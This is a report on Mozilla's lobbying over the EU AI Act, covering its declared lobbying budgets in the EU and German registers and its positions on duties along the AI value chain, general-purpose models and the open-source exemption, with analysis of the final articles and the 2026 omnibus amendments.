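# Mozilla's lobbying in Brussels on the EU AI Act

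## Mozilla, the AI Act and the lobbying budgets Mozilla declares

Mozilla is a group of organisations best known for the Firefox web browser. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit in California, heads the group and owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. Mozilla has lobbied EU institutions on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, since the first draft. Organisations that lobby in Brussels declare their yearly costs, staff and topics in a public database, the EU Transparency Register. Each declares one sum for all its EU work, so the register does not show how much Mozilla spent on the AI Act alone.

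### The AI Act from proposal to amendment

The Mozilla Foundation's *How to make sure the EU AI Act delivers on its promise* calls the Act's approach risk-based. The Act builds on older EU product safety laws. It bans a few uses of AI wholly or in part. Short of a ban, the strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those for listed sensitive areas such as hiring or education. Most of those duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model and places it on the EU market. Deployers, organisations that use the system in their own work, have fewer duties. The final text also covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Providers of the largest ones, called GPAI models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training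 took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Raegan MacDonald, Mozilla's director of global public policy, welcomed the initiative the same day and added that much remained to be clarified. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022. The European Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. The Mozilla Foundation's *Today’s EU AI Act marks progress but coming months are crucial* (2023) called the vote a major milestone.

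The three institutions then went into trilogue, the closed negotiations in which they agree a final text. The rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT were a main point of dispute. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, accused the large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken those rules during the talks. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament and Council adopted the law in spring 2024, and it entered into force that August, with its duties starting in stages. Some of those duties have since changed under an amendment, the AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the institutions agreed on in May 2026.

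### Foundation and Corporation

Mozilla began in 1998 as an open-source project, whose code anyone may read, use and change. According to its annual report for 2018, the Mozilla Foundation, a charity under US tax law, backed "emerging leaders" and mobilised citizens, while the Mozilla Corporation created products, explored new technologies and advanced public policy. Mozilla has since added more organisations. Its *Guard the Open Internet* lists a venture fund, a company for open-source AI tools and a platform for sharing data, among others, and describes the Foundation's role as "philanthropic risk capital".

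According to the blogger Andrea Margiovanni, Mozilla's income in 2023 was about $653 million, of which roughly $495 million (76%) was royalties for the default search engine in Firefox. Google pays most of those royalties and is itself one of the ten biggest technology spenders on lobbying in Brussels. Mozilla's 2025 report gave its reserves as about $1.4 billion. Mozilla could therefore afford a large Brussels office, so a small lobbying budget would reflect a choice.

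### The entry in the EU register

*Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, reports that more than 17,000 organisations have an entry in the Transparency Register. Each organisation states whom it represents and how much money and staff time it puts into lobbying. Registrants calculate their own costs and usually give them as a range, for a whole year and for all EU files together. They give staff time as full-time equivalents (FTE), where 1.0 means one person working full time on lobbying.

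It matters which Mozilla organisation holds the entry, because the rules differ by type. LobbyFacts points out that since September 2021, non-commercial organisations have had to declare their total annual budget, while others declare what they spend on lobbying. (LobbyFacts is a website that copies the register and keeps its history; Corporate Europe Observatory runs it with the German group LobbyControl.) The figure in an entry under the Foundation's name could therefore include fellowships and grants around the world. If the entry were under the Corporation's name, the figure would be lobbying spending, which can be compared with Meta's or Google's. The change came five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it affects nearly the whole period of interest.

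The evidence suggests that the registered entity is the Corporation, but doesn't prove it. Mozilla's *Questionnaire for the Public Consultation* (2016), its response to a Commission consultation on online privacy, gave the register number 174457719063-67 and an office address in Brussels. It named the organisation only as "Mozilla" and described it as a global non-profit, which sounds more like the Foundation. Stronger evidence comes from mpoftheweek.pages.dev's *Michael McNamara* (2026), a third-party copy of the Parliament's meeting records. It lists a meeting between McNamara, an Irish MEP, and "Mozilla Corporation" on 14 April 2026, with a link to the register. The list labels organisations inconsistently, and OpenAI, for instance, appears sometimes as registered and sometimes as absent. But a misspelt or shortened name is more likely to lose a link than to create one. Mozilla's 2018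 report also placed public policy in the Corporation.

*The Über-Lobbyists* (Kergueno, 2017) includes a table of 24 Silicon Valley companies that lists Mozilla's lobbying costs as €100,000 for both 2016 and 2017. The two figures may come from a single declaration, because Kergueno took the data from LobbyFacts and carried an old figure forward wherever a company had not updated its entry. The article was published on 4 May 2017, so the second figure cannot be the cost of a full year's lobbying in 2017. Registrants declare their costs in bands, so €100,000 is probably the edge of a band, with the true cost somewhere near it.

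Even so, the table gives a fair idea of scale. Google declared €4.25 million and Facebook €1 million. Mozilla declared €100,000, the same as Airbnb, TripAdvisor and VMware. Mozilla's figure was less than 1% of the roughly €13.6 million that the 24 companies declared in total.

Mozilla's declared costs are unconfirmed for 2018 to 2025, a period that covers the whole negotiation of the AI Act. Its FTE count and listed files are unconfirmed for every year. These can be looked up on LobbyFacts, which has register data back to February 2012. Mozilla's earlier declaration of €100,000 predates the AI Act and is no guide to what it spent while Parliament and Council were rewriting the Act, because declared sums can change quickly. In the same table, Dropbox went from €9,999 to €300,000 within a year, and Google's sum more than tripled between 2014 and 2017.

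### Lobbying in Germany

Better figures exist for Mozilla's lobbying in Berlin. Germany keeps its own register of those who lobby the federal government or the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The registrant there is clearly the Mozilla Foundation, with a San Francisco address and a Berlin office. It first registered on 3 April 2024. The Bundestag has published three yearly versions of the entry, each titled *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*. The 2024 version covers lobbying in 2023, the 2025 version covers 2024, and the 2026 version covers 2025.

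| Year of lobbying | Declared cost in Germany | FTE | Named lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1 to €10,000 | 0.05 | Maximilian Gahntz |
| 2024 | €80,001 to €90,000 | 0.10 | Maximilian Gahntz |
| 2025 | €80,001 to €90,000 | 0.10 | Maximilian Gahntz |

All of this is German lobbying, so it does not belong in a total for Brussels. In each version of its entry, the Foundation ticks 15 fields of interest, from copyright to cybersecurity, but names only one legislative project, the effective national implementation of the AI Act. Each member state has to set up or appoint authorities to supervise the law, and the Foundation declares that it wants the German arrangements to allow effective oversight and enforcement. The declared cost is the closest thing to an AI Act budget in any of Mozilla's declarations, but it covers all of the Foundation's lobbying in Germany, and the entry also mentions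 wider campaigns on digital policy.

A tenth of a full-time post is half a day a week. If the €80,000 a year covered only that time, a full-time lobbyist would cost €800,000, so most of the money must have gone on something other than Gahntz's hours. The entry lists position papers, research reports, public and private events, and work by outside contractors, which could account for the rest, but it gives no breakdown. The increase from 2023 is also hard to interpret. Staff time doubled while the cost rose at least eightfold, which could mean a real expansion in the year the AI Act became law, or only a different way of counting once the Foundation had to file a regular yearly update.

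The Foundation's entries in the German register also offer some support for a report of layoffs. In November 2024 the news site TechCrunch ran the headline that the Foundation had laid off 30% of its staff and dropped its advocacy division. The source for the headline here is a social media thread by the user BohwaZ, which is weak evidence by itself. But in April 2024 the Foundation listed four people with authority to represent it, among them Ashley Boyd, senior vice president for global advocacy, and J. Bob Alotta, senior vice president for global programs. A year later only the president, Mark Surman, and the chief operating officer, Angela Plohman, remained on the list. Executives leave for many reasons, so the change does not confirm the 30% figure, but one would expect the head of advocacy to be gone from the list if the report was right.

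The Foundation's declared lobbying in Germany did not shrink when its advocacy team did. For 2025 it declared the same cost band, staff time and lobbyist as for 2024, and the AI Act remained its only project. Its work in Brussels is less clear, because if the Corporation holds the EU register entry, cuts at the Foundation might not have appeared there.

### How much the rest of the sector spends

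Every two years, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the lobbying budgets that the digital industry declares in the register. Both groups campaign for tighter lobbying rules, so they have an interest in large totals, but they count cautiously. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) used the lower end of each budget band, except for the smallest band, where it used the middle. The total was €113 million from 651 companies and associations, up from €97 million in 2021. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reported that the total had risen by a third, to €151 million, by 2025.

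A few companies account for much of this. The ten largest spenders declared €40 million in 2023 and €49 million in 2025, with Amazon alone adding €4.2 million, according to Euronews (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* cites figures showing that Meta had the largest budget, at more than €10 million, and an estimate of about 890 full-time lobbyists for the whole industry.

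Without the top ten's €40 million, the 2023 total leaves about €73 million for some 641 organisations that lobby on digital policy, or roughly €114,000 each. Mozilla's last confirmed spending, €100,000, was close to that average and small next to Google's, although the six-year gap between the figures limits the comparison.

In June 2026, Pisonero Hernández (2026) reported in *Tech giants top lobbying spending* that large technology companies spent €73 million on lobbying, including €10 million by Meta, €9 million by Amazon and €8 million by Apple. This total does not show a fall from €151 million, because the underlying study, LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), leaves out everyone who declares less than €1 million a year. An organisation spending what Mozilla declared in 2017 would fall far below that threshold. The study covers 173 companies and trade associations from all industries,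 which together declare €381.75 million.

### What the declared sums leave out

Part of the problem is the register itself. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, notes that the law does not oblige anyone to register and that there are no effective sanctions, which hurts the quality of the data. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), at least 12 of 175 large entries looked implausibly high, yet the group regards the sector totals as an underestimate. Neither finding concerns Mozilla, but both are reasons to treat any single declaration, including Mozilla's, as rough.

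Even an accurate figure would cover more than lobbying on the AI Act, and the register doesn't break down a year's spending by file. Mozilla's 2016 consultation form was about online privacy. According to Mozilla's *Transparency Report*, its European policy work in the second half of 2024 included privacy and encryption. The April 2026 meeting with McNamara concerned the Digital Omnibus, a parallel proposal that deals mainly with data and privacy law, although McNamara was then also the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI omnibus.

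It would also cover too little, because governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, and a company can lobby a ministry in Copenhagen or Madrid without having to declare the cost in Brussels. Records of such contacts are patchy. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* describes a Danish ministry that acknowledged meetings with technology companies and said it had kept no minutes. The German register fills this gap only for Germany, and only from the Foundation's 2023 activity onwards.

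For Mozilla, the larger omission is probably the Foundation's AI research, public campaigns and funding for fellows. This work can shape what legislators think a law should do, even if it isn't recorded as lobbying. BohwaZ quotes a US tax filing in which the Foundation reported spending almost $11 million on advocating for "trustworthy AI". The post doesn't make the year clear, and the sum presumably covers the whole world, so it can't be used as a European figure. If the figure is roughly right, the Foundation spent many times more on public advocacy about AI than it has declared for lobbying in Germany.

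Donors fund part of the Foundation's work, and its German entry declares gifts of about €7.1 million for 2023, €6.1 million for 2024 and €21.8 million for 2025. The three largest donors in 2025 were the Doris Duke, Ford and Mellon foundations, which paid for an arts and technology programme, fellowships and computing education. None of those purposes is lobbying on the AI Act, but fellows and researchers may well write about AI policy, and each registrant decides for itself whether such work counts as lobbying.

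Grants to other groups are harder still to trace. The Foundation is a partner in the European AI & Society Fund, in which several foundations pool money for civil society organisations that work on AI policy in Europe. All three versions of its German entry list the partnership under memberships, but none gives a figure for any money it pays into the fund. A group that used the fund's money to lobby in Brussels would report the spending in the Transparency Register under its own name, and the money would not appear in Mozilla's entry.

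## Duties along the value chain and for general-purpose models

Mozilla's first request in its 2022 position on the AI Act was for the law to give each duty to the firm in the value chain best placed to carry it out. The value chain runs from the firm that develops a model, through those that build on it, to those that use the product.

### A recruitment tool and the firms behind it

Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a policy brief on general-purpose AI, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company wants short summaries of job applicants' writing samples. It pays a large developer for access to a language model and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk, so somebody has to check the training data, document the design, test the tool and arrange for human oversight.

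The company can do only part of this. It has never seen the original training data, and the developer may regard both the data and the model's design as trade secrets. If the model picked up a bias against some groups from that data, the company might notice it in its own tests, but only the developer could trace the cause and correct it there.

The developer can't do everything either. It probably doesn't know that a customer is using the model for hiring, it has no access to the earlier applicants' samples, and it can't control whether recruiters read the originals or only the summaries. Often a third party, a small software firm, builds the tool and sells it to employers, which makes the firm the provider and the employer the deployer. The firm can test the tool before selling it, but only the employer can address the risk that recruiters will reject people based on the summary alone.

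### What Mozilla asked for

Gahntz's analysis in Mozilla's April 2022 position used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example. Summarising a short story with GPT-3 is low-risk, while assessing student essays with it is high-risk under the Act, and the developer may not know which a customer is doing. Gahntz wanted legislators to divide the duties between developers and deployers. Deployers would be responsible for how they used a system, but would not be given duties they couldn't fulfil. Developers would not be solely responsible for every use, but would have to help deployers comply. Some governments and MEPs wanted to shield developers entirely, which Gahntz called "an enormous handout" to some of the industry's most successful companies.

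In its November 2022 brief, Mozilla objected that the Commission's draft would place every duty of a provider on a firm that adapted a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. It thought this would hurt small firms and benefit large ones. Mozilla proposed that the developer meet every requirement it could, including those on risk management and technical design, and undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that a system complies with the Act. A recruiting company that adapted the system would test it in near-real conditions and arrange oversight, using information from the developer. Some duties would fall on both firms. At Mozilla's online debate that month with the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, Gahntz gave data governance as an example, because different firms may train the same system at different stages (Mozilla, 2022).

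The Council's position of December 2022 put some requirements on developers of general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. But it exempted developers that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. In the recruitment case, such an exclusion in the manual could have left the company with all the responsibility.

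This clause was one of the main targets of *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), an expert brief from April 2023 that Gahntz helped to lead. Mozilla counted 57 signatories at the launch and by August cited more than 60 experts and 12 institutions.

First, the signatories argued that general-purpose AI is a broad category, so the law should not cover only chatbots. They praised the Council for including functions such as image recognition and translation in its definition. Second, they argued that the models carry risks of their own, such as hate speech or the reproduction of private medical documents, which firms further down the chain can't effectively reduce. Third, they therefore wanted regulation to cover the whole product cycle, starting with data collection. Fourth, they said no developer should be able to avoid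 responsibility with a standard disclaimer, and compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform the people they are meant for. Fifth, they said legislators should not rely on narrow tests that turn scrutiny into box-ticking, and should consult civil society and independent researchers on how to evaluate models.

The second consideration is too strong, because a firm that builds on a model can filter some of its output, even if it can't change the original training data. A few months later, Mozilla wrote more carefully that some risks "can best — or only" be addressed by the original developer.

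That wording comes from Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter of 10 August 2023 to the Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and their colleagues from the other political groups. Parliament had by then voted for specific duties on "foundation models", its term for a similar category to GPAI models. Mozilla named three points that should not be up for negotiation in the trilogue:

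- Developers should have duties of their own, with due diligence and information sharing along the whole value chain.
- No developer should escape responsibility through a boilerplate disclaimer of the kind in the Council's text.
- The definition should cover any general-purpose system without one specific intended purpose, and not just the language and image models then in the news.

Mozilla also wanted changes to Parliament's text, which defined foundation models partly by their training "on broad data at scale". Mozilla objected that this neglected the model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the computing power used to train it. It warned that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, date quickly, miss many risks and often come from the developers themselves. It wanted a well-resourced AI Office, the body that would supervise these models,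 and guidance written with experts who had no current ties to the industry. Parliament's text already required developers to involve independent experts in assessing risks and testing models, but it didn't define independence, so Mozilla asked for criteria. It also asked for proportionate duties for open-source developers.

### The case for regulating uses

Google, Microsoft and others wanted obligations to depend on how a model is used. A model that can write poems and screen CVs has no single level of risk, and the firm that chooses the use knows most about the people it affects. The Commission's draft followed the same logic. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the December 2023 deal, the Commission had estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Duties on general-purpose models would also affect developers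 whose customers mostly use them for harmless purposes. Mozilla accepted much of the premise, since its GPT-3 example relies on the same distinction between uses. It disagreed about the risks already in the model before anyone chooses a use.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes a fierce lobbying campaign by large technology companies to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. The group concluded in early 2023 that the campaign had worked, because both Parliament and Council had postponed the question. That conclusion became outdated when Parliament voted in June.

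The most serious resistance came from governments at the end of 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for high-impact models only. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed even this. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with no European sanctions at first. On 27 November Spain told Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament would accept a code only alongside binding rules for models with systemic risk and basic duties for all foundation models, including providing technical information to firms that build on them. The same day, six industry groups wrote to the negotiators to complain of unclear definitions and ask for co-regulation, in which industry helps to write the detailed rules.

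The 8 December deal was closer to Parliament's position. The duties are binding, but developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The definition in Article 3

Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an annotated copy of the 2024 text, includes the Act's definition of a GPAI model. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many other systems or applications. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data only as an example, so it avoids the fault Mozilla found in Parliament's version.

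The definition is still narrower than Mozilla wanted. Mozilla's 2022 brief mentioned object-detection models that cloud companies sell to many customers, and the experts' 2023 brief added statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data. An object-detection model can serve many purposes, but it hardly performs a wide range of distinct tasks, so it probably falls outside the definition. The Council's wording, which the experts had praised, would have covered more of these tools.

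### Duties on model developers in Articles 51, 53 and 55

Article 53(1) applies to providers of all GPAI models, with an exemption for some open-source ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that intend to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The information for other firms must enable them to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers can't use a disclaimer to avoid this duty, which is close to what Mozilla had requested since 2022. When the rules took effect in August 2025, Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) noted that the organization had "long advocated" for them.

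However, all four duties concern documents, information and copyright. The developer has to describe the model's limitations to the firm that builds the recruitment tool, but Article 53(1) doesn't oblige it to reduce a bias against some applicants. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises Parliament's text of June 2023 as going further, requiring developers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The negotiators diluted those safeguards for most models, although Mozilla had urged them not to.

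The adopted Act keeps a duty to reduce risks for GPAI models with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, lists the extra requirements for these models: evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. Even this duty may not cover hiring bias. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and a developer could argue that hiring bias does not qualify because small models can be biased too.

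Article 51 sets the criteria for this tier, and they match Mozilla's request on size and compute fairly well. The main one is a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which negotiators chose after considering values from 10^21 to 10^26. Mozilla had pointed out that developers can build general models by training a smaller model on more data or a bigger model on less. Compute reflects both size and data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about as much compute as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 24 trillion, and both are just above 10^25. The Commission can also consider the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of users when it places a model in the tier. But Mozilla had asked for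 size and compute in the definition of a foundation model, whereas Article 51 uses them to separate the largest GPAI models from the rest.

Compute may also become a worse measure over time. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that developers can now make small models much more capable, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how the EU classifies models, supported the project, but the technical point doesn't depend on that interest.

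Mozilla's requests on benchmarks and experts had mixed results. The Act still uses benchmarks to identify models with systemic risk, but it also creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on evaluating models, which is close to what Mozilla wanted. On resources, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) stating that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate money and permanent staff. Mozilla had also asked for criteria to make Parliament's independent testing requirement meaningful, but Article 55 dropped the requirement and lets developers carry out their own evaluations.

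### Article 25 and the remains of the disclaimer

Article 25 covers high-risk AI systems that involve several firms. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a bare model is the tool's provider from the start. If a firm instead repurposes a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, for hiring, Article 25(1) makes that firm the provider. In both cases the firm has all the duties of a provider, much as in the Commission's draft that Mozilla had criticised. The developer doesn't have to put its model through a conformity assessment, as Mozilla had proposed. Fine-tuning adds little to a small firm's burden because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of that model only in exceptional cases.

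Under Article 25(2), the company that first sold the system must cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The AI omnibus made these duties more specific in 2026. Under the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, the company must provide, where relevant, technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

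But Article 25(2) does not apply if the original company has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This works much like the Council's clause, which also let a company avoid a duty by ruling out high-risk uses in writing. The Council's exception failed if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Article 25(2) has no such condition, which makes it more generous to developers in that respect. A company could forbid hiring uses, know that customers were ignoring the ban, and still have no duty to help them under this paragraph.

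The omnibus also added cooperation to the end of the provision, where the 2024 wording mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. This removed an argument that small firms might have made, that the original company still had to cooperate in other ways.

Still, the final Act drops most of the disclaimer route that Mozilla opposed. The Council's clause would have freed developers from all the requirements for general-purpose systems, while the exception in Article 25(2) removes only the duty to help a new provider. Under Articles 53 and 55, the developer of the underlying model must still document it, inform firms that build on it and, in the upper tier, reduce systemic risks.

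Article 25(4) offers a second way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs. The omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, making clear that model developers are covered. Article 25(4) has no exception for disclaimers. But a developer whose terms forbid hiring uses has little reason to sign such an agreement, and a small firm can do little to make it sign. The firm would probably have to find another supplier or meet all of a provider's duties without the help it needs.

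The exception has a reasonable defence. It seems unfair to make a company support a use it has forbidden, and a ban that customers respect may keep an unsuitable model out of hiring. The defence is weaker if the company knows customers are breaking the ban and keeps taking their money.

Gaps remain even when nobody uses a disclaimer. Meyers and colleagues point out that developers of GPAI models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor their models after release, or to exchange information about serious incidents with the firms that build on them. If one recruitment firm discovered that such a model was marking down certain applicants, the developer would not have to warn other firms using it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real value chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

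The omnibus also postponed the start of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed areas, which include hiring. For now, the developer of the model behind a recruitment tool has duties under Article 53, but the firm that sells the tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Civil liability

These articles set out duties to authorities and other firms, but not who must compensate an applicant screened out by a faulty tool. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with such claims, but later withdrew it. In April 2025, after the withdrawal, Mozilla published a report on liability along the value chain that it had commissioned from Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po.

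Botero Arcila addresses what lawyers call the "problem of many hands", in which several firms contribute to a system and an injured person can't tell which of them caused the harm. The report breaks the problem into three choices for legislators: the type of liability, how to share it among the firms, and how to make up for the injured person's lack of information. Its baseline proposal is to hold each firm liable for its own fault. To make this workable, the law would ease the burden of proof or shift it to the firms, and give claimants better access to evidence. The report also recommends that courts and regulators apply stricter rules in some cases, such as strict liability, under which a claimant doesn't have to prove fault.

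Proof is likely to be the hardest part for a rejected applicant. The fault could lie in the developer's training data, the samples used for fine-tuning or a recruiter's habit of reading only the summaries, and the applicant can see none of these. The developer's technical documentation would help, but Article 53 requires the developer to make it available to the authorities, not to applicants. Without the directive, an applicant's chances of obtaining it in court depend on which of the 27 member states' laws applies.

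## The exemption for open-source AI

The Act exempts some openly licensed systems and models from part of its requirements. In 2023, Mozilla supported lighter rules for open source but wanted the law to define "open source" and prevent abuse.

### Why open source is harder to define for AI

Anyone with an ordinary program's source code can usually see how it works, change it and rebuild it. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and reading them reveals very little. Understanding or rebuilding the model also requires the training data, the training code and documentation. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest secret.

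*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper by EleutherAI and five other organisations, gives an example of why the data matters. Journalists found that the photo app Lensa produced sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model. Because the model's training data was also public, a reporter could search it and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour, which would not have been possible with the weights alone.

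Licences also vary. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts only licences that allow use for any purpose. Some AI developers allow only research use, and others use "responsible AI licences" (RAIL), which forbid certain uses. The project behind BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,200 researchers worked on, chose a RAIL.

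The OSI published a separate definition for AI in October 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, explains that the OSI's definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, which copyright or privacy law may prevent a developer from sharing. Some critics would call systems released without their data "open weights" instead of open source. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still described the definition of open-source AI as unsettled in August 2026, but recommended that the EU use the OSI's version as a minimum condition for funding.

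### Mozilla's requests in 2023

Mozilla's *Openness and AI*, published during the trilogue, warned that companies could use loose meanings of "open" to reduce oversight. Mozilla therefore wanted special treatment only for technologies under licences in line with the OSI's definition for software. It said that if legislators also wanted to exempt research-only or RAIL releases, they should do so explicitly, without stretching the term. Open Future's *Mozilla position on Openness & AI in the AI Act* (2023) noted that this strict definition would exclude RAIL licences. Mozilla had cited BLOOM as an open-source project in the public interest, but BLOOM's licence would not have met the definition.

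Mozilla also asked for a minimum set of components that a developer must release, and suggested the model, its weights and its training data. The drafts left basic questions open, such as whether somebody who published only a training dataset would have the duties of a foundation model developer.

Mozilla also wanted revenue to be among the criteria for deciding when a project becomes commercial, with difficult cases assessed individually. It thought the intention to make money was a poor test by itself, because open-source licences have always allowed commercial use. For example, a programmer with a day job might accept some pay for maintaining a component that companies rely on. Mozilla expected the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, to combine exceptions with a revenue threshold of at least 10 to 20 million, presumably in euros.

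Mozilla wanted duties that open-source communities could manage, with safeguards against companies using the label to escape scrutiny. It argued that openness makes compliance easier for firms that use or build on a model, because they can test it themselves if they have the weights and check its data if the data is public. It again wanted regulators to judge case by case. That would help with unusual projects but reduce the certainty Mozilla was asking for, since a volunteer can't easily predict the result of an individual assessment.

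### The coalition paper

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published the July 2023 paper. Mozilla did not sign the paper but praised it for bringing "much needed clarity" to the debate.

The coalition's main concern was that Parliament had written its duties for foundation models with large companies in mind. EleutherAI and the other signatories gave practical examples:

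- A quality management system usually requires staff who know both the law and the technology, which a volunteer project can't afford.
- Projects that borrow computing time can't accurately measure the energy they use, because only the owner of the computers can do that.
- Parliament wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI itself had existed for nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity.

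The coalition proposed two levels of duties. All foundation models on the market or in service would have to meet requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models that developers supplied commercially or that passed a threshold set by the AI Office. In announcing the paper, Open Future (2023) stressed that the coalition was not seeking a full exemption for open-source foundation models.

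Mozilla and the coalition agreed that duties should be proportionate, but Mozilla was stricter about what could be called open source. The coalition accepted that definitions of open-source AI were not yet settled and did not ask for a particular licence standard. It was also more willing than Mozilla to use commercial supply as a dividing line.

The coalition made two requests that were not in Mozilla's paper. It wanted the law to state that sharing components in a public repository does not put them on the market, and it wanted the research exemption to allow limited testing in real-world conditions. The second request failed. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research and testing before release but not real-world tests.

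### Article 2(12) and open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, are put to a use banned under Article 5, or are covered by Article 50, which contains transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The omnibus left this wording unchanged.

*The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Its exceptions cover nearly all the systems on which the Act imposes substantial duties, so it exempts little. An openly licensed hiring tool would have to meet the same high-risk requirements as a proprietary one.

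For Mozilla, this is a strong safeguard against abuse, because no company can avoid the high-risk rules by publishing its code. But it does little to make duties proportionate, since a volunteer group that puts a high-risk system on the market gets no reduction in its duties for being open. Other articles of the Act simplify some of the paperwork for small providers, whether their systems are open or closed.

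### Article 53(2) and open-source models

The exemption for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models removes more obligations. A developer that qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Recital 104* of the AI Act explains that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

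The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of other open-source models got more than the coalition had requested, because it had been willing to accept technical documentation and risk assessment requirements for every foundation model on the market.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the weights and other parameters, and information on the model's architecture and use. Mozilla had asked for a minimum set of components, but the Act's set is smaller than the one it suggested because it leaves out training data. Kazeeva points out that the Act doesn't require training code either. Other EU laws are stricter on code. Both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive describe open-source software as having openly shared source code,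 according to Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024).

About two weeks before the duties took effect in August 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines interpreting these conditions. A licence does not meet them if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission once a user passes a certain size. This interpretation is close to Mozilla's request for licences in line with the OSI's definition.

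However, the Commission's guidelines also allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Some RAIL licences might therefore count as open source, although Mozilla had asked legislators to treat such licences as a separate category. The guidelines seem inconsistent, since another paragraph permits no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the developer and share the model on similar terms.

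### The monetisation test

Article 53(2) does not mention payment, but Recital 103 denies the exemption to components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", for example through technical support or the use of personal data. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, are an exception. Publishing a model in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

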